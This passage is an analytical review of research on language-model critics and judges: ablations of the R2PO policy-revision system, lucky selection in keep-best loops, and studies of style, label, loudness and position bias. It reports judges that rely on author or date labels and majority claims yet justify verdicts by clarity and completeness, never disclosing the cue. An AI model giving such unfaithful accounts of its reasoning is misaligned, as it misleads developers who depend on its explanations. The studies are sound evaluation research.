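Independent evidence suggests that models revise good answers too readily. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, five models gave ratings from 1 to 10 based on film reviews and could then change them. The mean squared error rose for every model, by 5 to 29 per cent, while the average error of human participants fell by 18 per cent. When models revised answers from other sources, they tended to improve those from weaker sources and worsen those from sources as good as or better than themselves. Unlike R2PO's critic, these models received no new information between attempts, but the pattern supports a rule that depends on how good the original answer is.

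To find out how much R2PO's rule matters, Abu Hara and colleagues ran the system with the threshold halved, and again with the rule disabled. The critic still received the median trace and the statistics. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across ten runs:

| | CartPole | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Full R2PO | 474.67 ± 16.90 | 2.51 ± 0.21 |
| Threshold halved | 446.05 ± 49.68 | 2.51 ± 0.48 |
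| Rule disabled | 438.36 ± 63.90 | 2.40 ± 0.59 |
| ThreeTraj, for comparison | 432.08 ± 59.56 | 1.83 ± 0.79 |

On CartPole, full R2PO's advantage over ThreeTraj is about 43 points, and disabling the rule removes 36 of them. The median trace and the statistics could have added at most the remaining 6. On Pong, by contrast, disabling the rule removes only 0.11 points of a 0.68-point advantage.

The researchers conclude that the median and the statistics provide "the bulk of R2PO's gains", with the rule adding stability. This is a reasonable reading of the Pong results, but on CartPole it holds only in comparison with older methods. The best older language-model method there was ProPS, in which a model proposes parameters from past rewards alone. It averaged 258, and R2PO without the rule beat it by 180 points. But ThreeTraj beat ProPS by 174 points, and another version called CriticOnly, which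 drafts, criticizes and revises a policy within a single call and never sees a rollout, beat it by 160. Most of the gain on CartPole therefore doesn't require R2PO's particular choice of evidence.

Ten runs per condition also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 36-point drop on CartPole isn't statistically significant by the same test as before (p ≈ 0.11). The rule's effect on the spread between runs is clearer. Without the rule, the standard deviation was nearly four times as large on CartPole and nearly three times as large on Pong.

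This test has a more basic problem. The rule printed in the critic's prompt is to leave a policy alone when its reward is *at or above* the threshold. Halving the threshold should therefore make the critic leave more policies alone, but the researchers describe this as weakening the rule. They also list the disabled condition as a threshold of minus infinity. If their program inserted that value into the prompt, the prompt would have told the critic to leave every policy alone. In that case, the 438 points on CartPole came from applying the rule everywhere, and the calculation above can't separate the rule's contribution from that of the statistics. The program may instead have removed the instruction, which would make the comparison sound, but the paper doesn't specify this.

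### What aggregate statistics can and can't fix

Statistics give the critic information that a few traces leave out, namely how often a failure happens. They don't necessarily stop it from concentrating on that failure. In one example from full R2PO, a CartPole controller averaged 490.15, with 19 perfect runs out of 20 and a lowest score of 303. (A figure in the paper, which Abu Hara and colleagues repeat on their project page, gives the lowest score as 436. That can't be right, because 19 scores of 500 and one of 436 would average 496.8. The 303 in the paper's appendix fits the mean exactly.)

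The critic described the policy as already highly effective, but still set out to "eliminate this outlier". It attributed the failure to a slightly weak push to the right at a particular angle of the pole, although it had been given only the trace of a perfect run, which could not show what happened in the failed one. It then changed a single number by 0.5, which the rule allowed, and the mean rose by 3.55 points to 493.70. The researchers present this as a careful repair guided by statistics. The edit was small, but an unchanged controller could easily have gained as much by luck. For example, one run of 374 and 19 perfect ones would also average 493.70.

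The cutoff for success also matters. In the Pong example above, the report counts a game as a success if it reaches a reward of 1, although the maximum is 3. If the report always uses that cutoff, a controller that returned the first ball and missed the second in every game would be counted as successful in all 20 games.

A model may also give a summary the wrong weight, even when its numbers are accurate and well chosen. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this on nine open-weight models using coin tosses. Each model saw either a sequence of tosses or just the number of heads and tails, and predicted how often the coin would land heads. The researchers then added new tosses and measured how far the prediction moved. An ideal reasoner would give 64 earlier tosses the same weight as 64 new ones in either format. The models treated them as worth between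 20 and 53 tosses when they saw the sequence, and between 9 and 151 when they saw the totals. Larger models were no more accurate.

Replacing traces with statistics could therefore make a critic give too little or too much weight to the typical result. But when the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the same 64 tosses counted as between 58 and 67 in both formats. This suggests asking a critic to state how many runs failed before it proposes an edit, although Li and colleagues studied coin predictions, not policy revisions. The models also relied on the counts they had written even when those counts were wrong.

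A critic can read good statistics correctly and still make a bad edit. The CartPole controller that fell from 436.05 to 173.30 under full R2PO had started with 15 perfect runs, five failures and a lowest score of 204. The critic read these figures correctly, called the failures sporadic and made two small changes. The leave-alone rule didn't apply because the controller was below the threshold of 480, and five failures in 20 runs were a good reason to try to improve it.

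The critic's explanation contains a simpler error than the hallucinated numbers the researchers blamed. The critic wrote that it would "tighten the bias gap" between the constants for pushing left and right, which were −1.8 and −2.0, but it widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.5 by changing the first to −1.5. Ten iterations later in the same run, the controller from the previous example reached 493.70 with both constants at −2.0 and all other settings as they were originally, so the critic's plan to narrow the gap was probably a good one.

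### What keep-best selection adds

In that case, the selection step caught a bad revision that the statistics had not prevented. The revised controller scored lower, so the system kept the original. AlwaysCritic gives the critic the same evidence as RepTraj but adopts every revision, and it scored lower than RepTraj on all ten tasks. On the inverted pendulum, RepTraj averaged 380 and AlwaysCritic 141. Their critics made harmful revisions at fairly similar rates (34 per cent on CartPole and 31.6 per cent on Pong for AlwaysCritic), so most of RepTraj's advantage probably comes from rejecting bad revisions rather than making fewer of them.

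Part of the advantage may not be real, however, because keeping the better of two noisy scores also favors lucky runs. For example, the scores of the controller that averaged 436.05 varied so much that the mean of 20 runs has a standard error of about 25 points. If the critic had left that controller unchanged and the simulator had tested it again, the better of the two means would have been about 14 points above the true value on average. AlwaysCritic's scores are not inflated in this way if, as seems likely, the reported rewards are those of the versions each system adopted.

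Selection can also accept a harmful revision. For a controller that variable, the difference between two batches has a standard error of about 35 points. A revision that lowered the true mean by 35 points would still score higher about one time in six, and in those cases the measured gain would average 18 points.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this problem in systems where language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test. After the first rewrite, 4 to 39 per cent of proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting. The final version's score overstated its accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a change did no better than keeping whichever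 version scored higher.

These systems reused the same questions, while R2PO plays new games for every test, so the size of their overstatement can't be applied to R2PO. R2PO's noise comes from a different source, as the same controller can score differently each time, and Hu and Tang expect this kind of randomness to make the problem of lucky selection worse. The best rewards in the R2PO experiments need particular caution. On CartPole, both ThreeTraj and full R2PO found a controller with a perfect average of 500 in all ten of their runs, but a controller that fails in 5 per cent of games would still have a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 games without failing.

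A separate test at the end can correct the reported score. When Hu and Tang compared the first and last instructions on 64 questions that were not used for selection, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. For R2PO, the equivalent would be to play new games with the final controller and report only the score from those games.

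## Experiments that add a conspicuous but irrelevant feature

The versions of R2PO differed in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one conspicuous run. Planted-feature experiments are more controlled. The researcher adds one noticeable but irrelevant feature to an output and counts how often the verdict changes.

The count needs a baseline. Some researchers use the rate that random choices would produce, and others use the judge's verdict on the same pair before they added the feature. A few also ask people to judge the altered outputs, which helps when it is debatable whether the feature is irrelevant.

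### An early benchmark

CoBBLEr, a 2023 benchmark, is one of the earliest large tests of this kind. Koo and colleagues collected answers to 50 questions from 15 models and had each model judge all 5,250 pairs, in both orders. They later added a 16th model. In the majority-opinion test, the prompt included a sentence saying that most people preferred one of the two answers, such as "85% believe that System Star is better." In the distraction test, the prompt included an irrelevant remark about one of the systems. For the length test, they added nothing to the prompt and counted how often the judge preferred the longer answer.

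| | Chose the longer answer | Chose the "majority" answer | Chose the answer with the irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| InstructGPT | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Human raters | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Ten of the 16 models chose the supposed majority favourite more than 70 per cent of the time. The irrelevant remark had less effect, though three models with 12 or 13 billion parameters chose the answer it mentioned in about 80 per cent of cases.

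The baseline of 0.25 is probably too low, because it assumes that the judge chooses at random. A consistent judge that ignored the remark would pick the mentioned answer whenever it was the better one, which would be about half the time if the researchers randomly chose which answer to mention. By that standard, the human raters' 0.47 needn't indicate bias, and GPT-4's zeros are strange, since they imply that it rejected the mentioned answer even when it was better. Scores around 0.8 are well above both baselines.

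The length test has a different problem, because a longer answer may be better. GPT-4 preferred longer answers 71 per cent of the time when they came from large models but only 46 per cent when they came from small ones, so quality may account for some of its preference. Newer judges may also be less affected by length. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments that found a negligible preference for wordiness in every judge.

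### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the review format affects how easily style sways a judge. It used four open-weight judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. Each judge either compared two answers, in both orders, or scored each answer alone from 1 to 7.

In one experiment, the researchers recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer in an assertive, wordy or flattering style, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any errors. The rewritten answer beat the other in about 35 per cent of direct comparisons, but in only 9 or 10 per cent when the judge scored the answers separately. All three styles had about the same effect. Larger judges were no more resistant overall, and the 70-billion-parameter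 Llama model reversed its preference more often than the 3-billion-parameter one (38 per cent against 33).

These rates measure how often the judges changed their verdicts, and some of those changes may have been justified. A rewrite by a capable model could make an answer clearer as well as more assertive, and a comparison with a neutral paraphrase would have shown how much of the effect came from style. Assertiveness can also be relevant to quality. Chen and colleagues treat removing a hedge as a change of substance when the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim, and in that case a good judge should mark the assertive version down.

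In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues avoided this problem by having the judges assess only whether an answer followed three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. When the judges compared two answers that both followed every instruction, they declared a tie at most 7.3 per cent of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. When they scored the same answers separately, they gave them equal scores in 85 to 93 per cent of cases.

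The researchers also compared fully compliant answers with answers that broke one, two or three instructions. Judges usually identified the better answer, whether they compared the two directly or scored each separately, until the researchers made the worse answer more assertive. Accuracy then fell sharply in direct comparisons, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, but hardly changed for separate scores. This is the more convincing result because it shows that the judges who scored answers separately still noticed real faults while ignoring the style.

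### Why comparing two outputs can amplify a bias

A judge may have the same slight preference for assertive answers in both formats, yet show it much more in one of them. Suppose it adds a small bonus $b$ to its impression of any assertive answer. In a direct comparison, it prefers an assertive answer A to a plain answer B whenever

$$q_A + b > q_B,$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are its impressions of their quality. If the two answers are equally good, any bonus above zero decides the verdict every time. If the judge instead scores each answer alone and rounds to a whole number, a bonus of 0.2 points raises the score only when it carries the impression past a rounding boundary. With impressions spread evenly between boundaries, that happens in one case out of five, and the other four end in ties.

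Rounding could therefore explain much of the gap that Tripathi and colleagues found between the formats for equally good answers, even if the judge reads them the same way in both. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, propose that comparison also changes what the judge pays attention to. They liken the judge to an interviewer who must choose between two candidates for an engineering job and picks the more fluent speaker over the one with better technical skills.

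Their main test used 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, a benchmark in which one answer follows the instructions and the other looks impressive but doesn't. The separate scores in this test were averages weighted by the probability the model gave to each possible score, so they included fractions and small differences did not disappear in rounding. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer, in per cent:

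| | Scored separately | Compared directly | Separate notes, both answers in view | Separate notes, one answer in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4 | 48.6 | 61.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

Every judge did worse when it compared the answers directly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the impressive but wrong answer almost two-thirds of the time. Rounding can't explain this, so the result supports the idea that a judge evaluates an answer differently when another is beside it.

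The last two columns are better evidence for that idea. In both, the judge wrote notes on each answer and then compared them. The last column shows a method called PRePair, in which the judge wrote each set of notes before seeing the other answer. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 38 to 54 per cent, and the other judges' accuracy by 2 to 10 points, except for GPT-4o. Seeing the second answer seems to have affected the notes on the first. However, GPT-4o, the strongest judge, showed no difference, and its results for all four methods were within two points of one another. Better models may be less prone to this problem.

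Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations that led to wrong verdicts in direct comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge accurately described the weakness of the answer it then chose. This suggests the judges detected the fault in those cases but gave it too little weight. However, the researchers had asked for the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, so a judge might have listed the fault without treating it as important.

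### A test with recorded speech

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, ran similar tests on six models that judge the quality of speech recordings. Sound suits this research because researchers can make a recording louder without changing anything else about it. The team also had 15 listeners judge a sample of the recording pairs, to distinguish the models' biases from ordinary human preferences.

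When one version of a recording was 6 decibels louder, all five judges that could compare recordings preferred it, choosing it 58 per cent of the time on average (with ties counted as half). The human listeners chose it 61 per cent of the time. Loudness therefore misleads people too, and the judges' preference is an error only because raising the volume doesn't improve the speech.

The wording of the speech produced a bigger gap between judges and people. Given two sentences with the same meaning, the judges preferred the richer wording 71 per cent of the time, while listeners had no clear preference (55 per cent). The length of the recordings didn't explain this, because the judges favoured the shorter recording slightly less when Huo and colleagues extended it with silence or by repeating the words. So an apparent preference for length may be a preference for the varied material that long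 outputs usually contain. Judges also preferred cheerful delivery to neutral a little more than half the time, whereas people usually preferred neutral. Both disliked sad delivery, and people disliked it more.

As in the text experiments, these preferences were clearest when a judge compared two recordings directly. One judge gave the louder and quieter versions identical scores when scoring them separately, but favoured the louder one when comparing them. Another barely changed a recording's score when the researchers added a harmless second of silence at each end, but in direct comparisons it chose the padded version over the original only 7 per cent of the time. The other judges reacted less consistently to the silence.

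### Labels for dates and authors

A label is an even simpler cue, because the researcher can leave the output itself untouched. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached labels to 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. One sentence stated when each text was written or who wrote it, and the researchers then swapped the labels. The table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when it had the first label of each pair:

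| | GPT-4o, factual answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human or unknown author | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model or unknown author | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Human expert or unknown author | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The researchers call this figure the proportion of verdicts that flipped, but they calculated it as a difference between two selection rates. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so more verdicts may have changed than the table shows. In a sample of 100 pairs, a net shift of five or fewer can't be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, even if no pair moved the other way. None of the four results in the row for language models and unknown authors is significant on its own, though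 all of them are in the same direction.

Whether these labels are irrelevant is also debatable. A judge that can't check a scientific answer might reasonably trust an expert over an unknown author, or a 2025 text over one from 1950. Both judges relied on dates more for factual answers than for stories, which fits this explanation. But the preference for stories by people over stories by language models is harder to defend, because the judge could read both stories.

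A judge that uses a label should disclose that it did so, whatever the reason. Neither judge ever did, so the earlier finding about GPT-4o and date labels extends to every label in the study. The judges instead justified their choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness. Marioriyad and colleagues had asked for only a brief explanation, which may have encouraged omissions, but a developer who read these explanations would have had no sign that the labels mattered. Huo and colleagues found much the same with speech. The explanations they checked from one judge never used a word for loudness, and explanations rarely mentioned silence or richer wording. The judges mentioned repeated speech more often, but in at most 28 per cent of cases.

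### Whether explanations follow the evidence or the cue

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges' explanations changed when only the cue did. Most of their experiments used pairs of summaries that the same language model had written as paraphrases of each other. Five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared the summaries without labels, with labels that attributed one to a language model and the other to an older summarization method, with those labels swapped, or with credible-sounding but uninformative labels.

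The researchers conclude that ordinary judges are highly sensitive to labels, but their figures don't clearly show this. Among the verdicts that changed when labels were added, they measured the share that moved in the direction the labels favoured. This share was 1.00 with the original labels but about 0 with the swapped ones. A judge that followed the labels should have had a high share in both cases. A judge would produce the pattern they found if it moved towards the same summary whatever the labels were. A share of 1.00 could also reflect only a few changed verdicts, because the measure leaves out those that stayed the same.

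In another test, judges who saw swapped labels and then learned the true ones changed their verdicts 76 to 85 per cent of the time. Models often reconsider when someone corrects them or asks again, so this result needs a comparison with judges who were asked again without new labels.

The measurements of the explanations are also hard to interpret. When the verdict stayed the same, the reported distance between explanations with and without labels was about 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. Even two unrelated texts would normally score around 0.5, so these numbers may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a separate measure the paper also defines. The researchers also measured whether each explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favoured label or the other one. The highest result was about 0.43,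 which means that fewer than half of the explanations leaned towards the favoured label.

Their style experiments give clearer results. Padding one summary with redundant text moved 4 to 11 per cent of verdicts towards it, and rewriting it in a more confident tone had a similar effect. Between 30 and 55 per cent of explanations echoed the padding, and 48 to 67 per cent echoed the confident tone. This is compatible with the other studies, in which explanations did not mention the labels, because a judge that praises padding as "detail" mentions the cue but presents it as a real merit.

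Asking for more structured reasoning made the bias worse. When the prompt told judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, padding changed 9 to 14 per cent of verdicts, and up to 70 per cent of explanations echoed it. The list of criteria may have given judges more places to credit the padding. In the method that worked best, judges wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the text, then scored the summaries from those notes alone. Padding then changed at most 2 per cent of verdicts, and 15 to 26 per cent of explanations echoed it.

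With that method, judges also declared a tie for 82 to 94 per cent of equivalent pairs, against almost none with the ordinary prompt. A tie is the right verdict for two paraphrases, but a judge that called every pair a tie would do just as well on this test. Tapwal and colleagues would need to test pairs that differ in quality to show that their method doesn't hide real differences. They acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals and studied only summaries.

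### Planted flaws and halo effects

None of these experiments tests whether a judge can weigh a rare failure among many good outputs, as R2PO's critic had to do. Most of them add an attractive feature, such as confidence or an expert's name, to one of two outputs. A judge should give an irrelevant feature no weight, but it should give a real failure some weight and has to decide how much. It could be easily impressed by style and still weigh failures correctly, or ignore style and weigh failures badly.

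Chen and colleagues planted real flaws in individual scientific claims, and the judges tended to miss them. The researchers made small edits that turned an acceptable claim into an overstatement, for instance by extending it from one case to all cases, and had people confirm that the correct verdict had changed. They also made harmless edits to wording and layout. The seven judges kept the same verdict after 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the harmful ones. They were better at noticing when an edit broadened a claim than when it made the claim sound more certain. The flaws were apparently not conspicuous enough for the judges to overweight them.

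The closest evidence about larger sets comes from a smaller experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, in which two Llama 3 models ranked three answers. Replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17 per cent of cases, and did so more often when the replaced answer came first in the prompt. An output can therefore affect how a judge compares the others, but the researchers didn't vary how conspicuous the replacement was. To test salience, they could give a critic 20 runs with one failure and make that failure look either dramatic or dull, keeping its score and everything else the same. If the critic estimated a lower average or proposed a larger edit after the dramatic failure, salience would clearly be the cause.

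Halo effects are a related problem within a single output, in which an overall impression or one striking quality affects the scores for other qualities. Psychologists have documented them in human ratings since the 1920s, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews evidence that language models often mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in 12 models that graded student essays. Each model scored the Portuguese essays on five skills. He used a statistical model to account for differences between essays, judges and skills, then checked whether the remaining errors rose and fell together. They did when the model gave all the scores in one response, and asking for each score in a separate call halved the effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges consider one criterion at a time to avoid halo.

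It isn't clear that language-model judges are more prone to the halo effect than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that judges showed at least as much halo as trained human graders, but the two groups had scored different sets of essays. When he compared them on the same essays and scales, no judge showed more halo than the more susceptible of the two human graders. His study measured how scores vary together and didn't plant a flaw, so it can't show which quality influenced the others.

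### What separate scoring gains and loses

If comparison amplifies superficial features, developers could have the judge score each output alone. The adversarial tests support this, but results on ordinary answers favour direct comparison. Jeong and colleagues ran the same methods on 1,131 human verdicts from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that nobody had designed to mislead a judge. The figures show how often the judge agreed with people, in per cent:

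| | Scored separately | Compared directly | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Switching GPT-4o from comparing answers to scoring them separately gained about 2 points on the adversarial pairs and lost 17 on the ordinary ones. A developer with a strong judge and ordinary outputs would have little reason to switch. Some of the loss probably comes from coarse scores. The judges' MT-Bench scores didn't include the fractions used in the adversarial test, so two answers of slightly different quality can easily both get an 8.

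Measuring judges by their agreement with people may also exaggerate the advantage of comparison. Chen and colleagues found that a simple predictor using only surface features reproduced 67.4 per cent of MT-Bench's human votes, about the same as the best judges in the table. The two studies may have handled ties differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But if people and judges both prefer answers that look good, a judge can agree with people more often without being better at recognising quality. Remeli and Hardt, however, argue in *Correct Looks Better* that pairwise comparisons do reveal which models are more accurate.

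Scores that change little with style can still be wrong. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six chatbots in two ways, by having a judge compare answers directly and by having it score them separately, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. Those chatbots rose considerably under direct comparison and less under separate scoring. However, separate scoring had placed GPT-4 among the bottom three before the answers were changed, below weaker models such as Alpaca-13B. An error that large makes the ranking's resistance to style a weak argument for separate scoring.

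PRePair is a reasonable compromise. It kept most of the benefit of reading outputs separately on adversarial pairs, and scored at most 3 points below direct comparison on ordinary pairs. It requires an extra model call for each output, but a developer can reuse the notes from that call whenever the output appears in another comparison.

If a critic assesses each of $K$ rollouts separately and a program averages the results, every rollout has a weight of $1/K$, however dramatic it looks. That would protect the estimate of the policy's performance from salience bias, but not the next step, in which the critic has to read the notes on all the rollouts together and decide what to change.

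## Experiments that swap the order of two answers

Swapping two answers, unlike planting a feature, leaves their wording unchanged. It also takes only one more call to the model, which helps explain why researchers have measured position bias more thoroughly than most other biases in LLM judges.

### What the swap test measures

In an invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, X and Y, once in each order, and has to pick a winner every time:

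| Winner when X comes first | Winner when Y comes first | What the judge did | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | Chose X both times | 40 |
| Y | Y | Chose Y both times | 25 |
| X | Y | Chose the first answer both times | 28 |
| Y | X | Chose the last answer both times | 7 |

Position consistency is 65 per cent, the total of the top two rows. The *first-pick rate* is the share of all verdicts that go to whichever answer comes first. Each consistent pair contributes one first pick, because its winner comes first once and last once. The 28 pairs in the third row contribute two each and the seven in the fourth row contribute none, so the judge made 121 first picks in 200 verdicts, or 60.5 per cent. If $F$ is the share of pairs on which the first answer won both times and $L$ is the share on which the last answer did, then

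$$\text{first-pick rate} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{F - L}{2}.$$

Order can affect a judge's choices even when its first-pick rate is 50 per cent, because the judge may favour the first answer on some pairs and the last answer on just as many others. Only its low consistency would reveal the effect.

Some researchers divide by the number of inconsistent pairs instead of all pairs. By that count, the judge in the example favoured the first answer in 80 per cent of pairs (28 of 35). Shi and colleagues point out in *Judging the Judges* that this method penalises consistent judges. A judge that changed its verdict on only two pairs in 100, choosing whichever answer came first in both orders, would appear 100 per cent biased. They combine the two methods into a score that runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to 1 for one that always picks the last.

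### Separating order effects from noise

A judge may also change its verdict when the input is the same, because language models generate text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature 0 a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, while at temperature 1 it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities.

Running the same prompt several times in the same order measures this noise. Shi and colleagues define *repetition stability* as the share of runs that agree with the most common verdict, averaged over all prompts. They used three runs per prompt, so a judge that chose between two options at random would still score 75 per cent on average.

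Repeated runs are necessary because noise and order effects both lower position consistency. Suppose a judge picks X with probability $p$ when X comes first and $q$ when X comes last. Two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two runs in the same order disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, depending on the order. The difference between the first figure and the average of the other two is

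$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2.$$

If a judge picks answer A with probability $p = 0.8$ when A comes first and $q = 0.6$ when A comes second, it changes its verdict 44 per cent of the time after a swap. But it also changes its verdict 40 per cent of the time, on average, when the order stays the same. Anyone who ran only the swap would probably attribute most of the inconsistency to position, which added only 4 percentage points. Coming first still raises A's chance of winning by 20 points, which is a serious bias. Position consistency is therefore a poor measure of order effects when the judge is noisy, and the first-pick rate or a direct comparison of $p$ and $q$ is better.

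If order has no effect on a judge, noise will change which answer it prefers in at most half of the swaps. A rate well above 50 per cent therefore has to involve position, and a researcher can conclude this without repeated runs.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much verdicts vary across repeated runs. Two OpenAI models judged pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common one, and for each judge there were eight questions on which more than 20 per cent did. At temperature 0, the average fell from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers in every run, so these figures combine noise with any order effects.

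Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, argues that published measurements of position bias in these tests depend on a single reshuffling of the options, so they don't separate the bias from random variation. Tamba's tool runs each question with the options in every possible order.

### From Claude-v1 to GPT-5.4

Zheng and colleagues published some of the earliest figures in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. The remaining percentage in each row is replies in the wrong format:

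| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Part of Claude-v1's bias was apparently a preference for the name "Assistant A" rather than for the first position. When the researchers renamed the two assistants, the share of pairs on which it favoured the first answer fell from 75 to 11 per cent, and it favoured the second answer on 29 per cent. In most swap tests, the label A or 1 stays with the first position, so the position bias they measure can include a preference for the label.

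*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024) showed that the order of the answers can decide which model wins a comparison. With ChatGPT as the judge, changing only the order could make Vicuna-13B, a weaker chatbot, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions.

Newer models still show position bias. In April 2026, Lech Mazur (2026) announced a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same short story. Among pairs on which a model gave a definite verdict in both orders, the median model changed its choice 45 per cent of the time when the order was swapped. GPT-5.4 was the worst, at 66 per cent. The average first-pick rate was 63 per cent, so the share of pairs on which models chose whichever story came first in both orders was about 26 percentage points higher than the share on which they chose whichever came second. Judges also rated a story an average of 0.26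 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, when it came first. Mistral Large 3 was an exception and tended to favour the second story.

*Ingest* (2026), a catalogue entry for the benchmark, lists 193 story pairs, 386 prompts and 10,422 answers. That is exactly 27 answers per prompt, so each of 27 models probably judged each prompt once. Without repeated runs, noise could account for much of the median model's 45 per cent, but not for GPT-5.4's 66 per cent, which is well above the 50 per cent limit, or for the general lean towards the first story.

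Mazur also let models decline to choose, which makes the flip rates harder to compare, because a judge that avoids difficult pairs will look more consistent than one that attempts them all. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20 per cent, but gave usable verdicts on only 55 per cent of pairs. Mazur considered ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the best overall because they combined low flip rates with good coverage.

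### How much the quality gap matters

Zheng and Mazur both used pairs nearly equal in quality, where order is most likely to change the verdict. To study ordinary pairs, Shi and colleagues collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 judges on answers that about 40 models wrote for 22 tasks. They concluded that the gap in quality between two answers strongly affects how often a judge picks the same answer after the order is swapped, while the length of the answers has little effect. The same judge could favour the first answer on one task and the last on another.

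This conclusion about quality is plausible, but the evidence for it may be weaker than it looks because of how they measured the gap. They estimated quality from the judge's own verdicts, counting each consistent win as a full win and each tie or inconsistent pair as half a win. The gap is the distance between the win rate and 50 per cent. If a judge is inconsistent on 80 per cent of pairs, those pairs contribute 40 points to the win rate, which must then fall between 40 and 60 per cent. The measured gap can't be more than 10 points, even if one model's answers are far better than the other's. Low consistency therefore guarantees a small gap, and some of the correlation between the two comes from the way the gap is calculated. Human ratings of the answers would have given an independent measure of quality.

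### Opposite results for GPT-4o-mini

Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about GPT-4o-mini. Yagubyan reports that it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, report that it favoured the second on 273 of 329 "biased samples". The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Yagubyan | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 29 questions in ten categories, including coding, maths and ethics | Comparing two summaries of a text |
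| Prompt | Judge overall quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness; reply A, B or tie | Say which summary is better; reply A, B or C for a tie |
| Temperature | 1 | 0 |
| Order | Random in each of 50 runs | Each pair once in each order |
| Unit counted | Questions on which "A" was the most common verdict | Pairs on which the verdict changed after the swap |

Zhang and colleagues' result comes from a true swap test. On 273 pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second, both before and after the swap. It chose whichever came first on only 27 pairs, and 29 pairs followed other patterns. The 273 pairs are 83 per cent of the 329 inconsistent pairs, not of all pairs. If the test covered the same 1,000 comparisons that the researchers analyse elsewhere, GPT-4o-mini followed the second position on about 27 per cent of all pairs and chose the same summary in both orders on about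 two-thirds.

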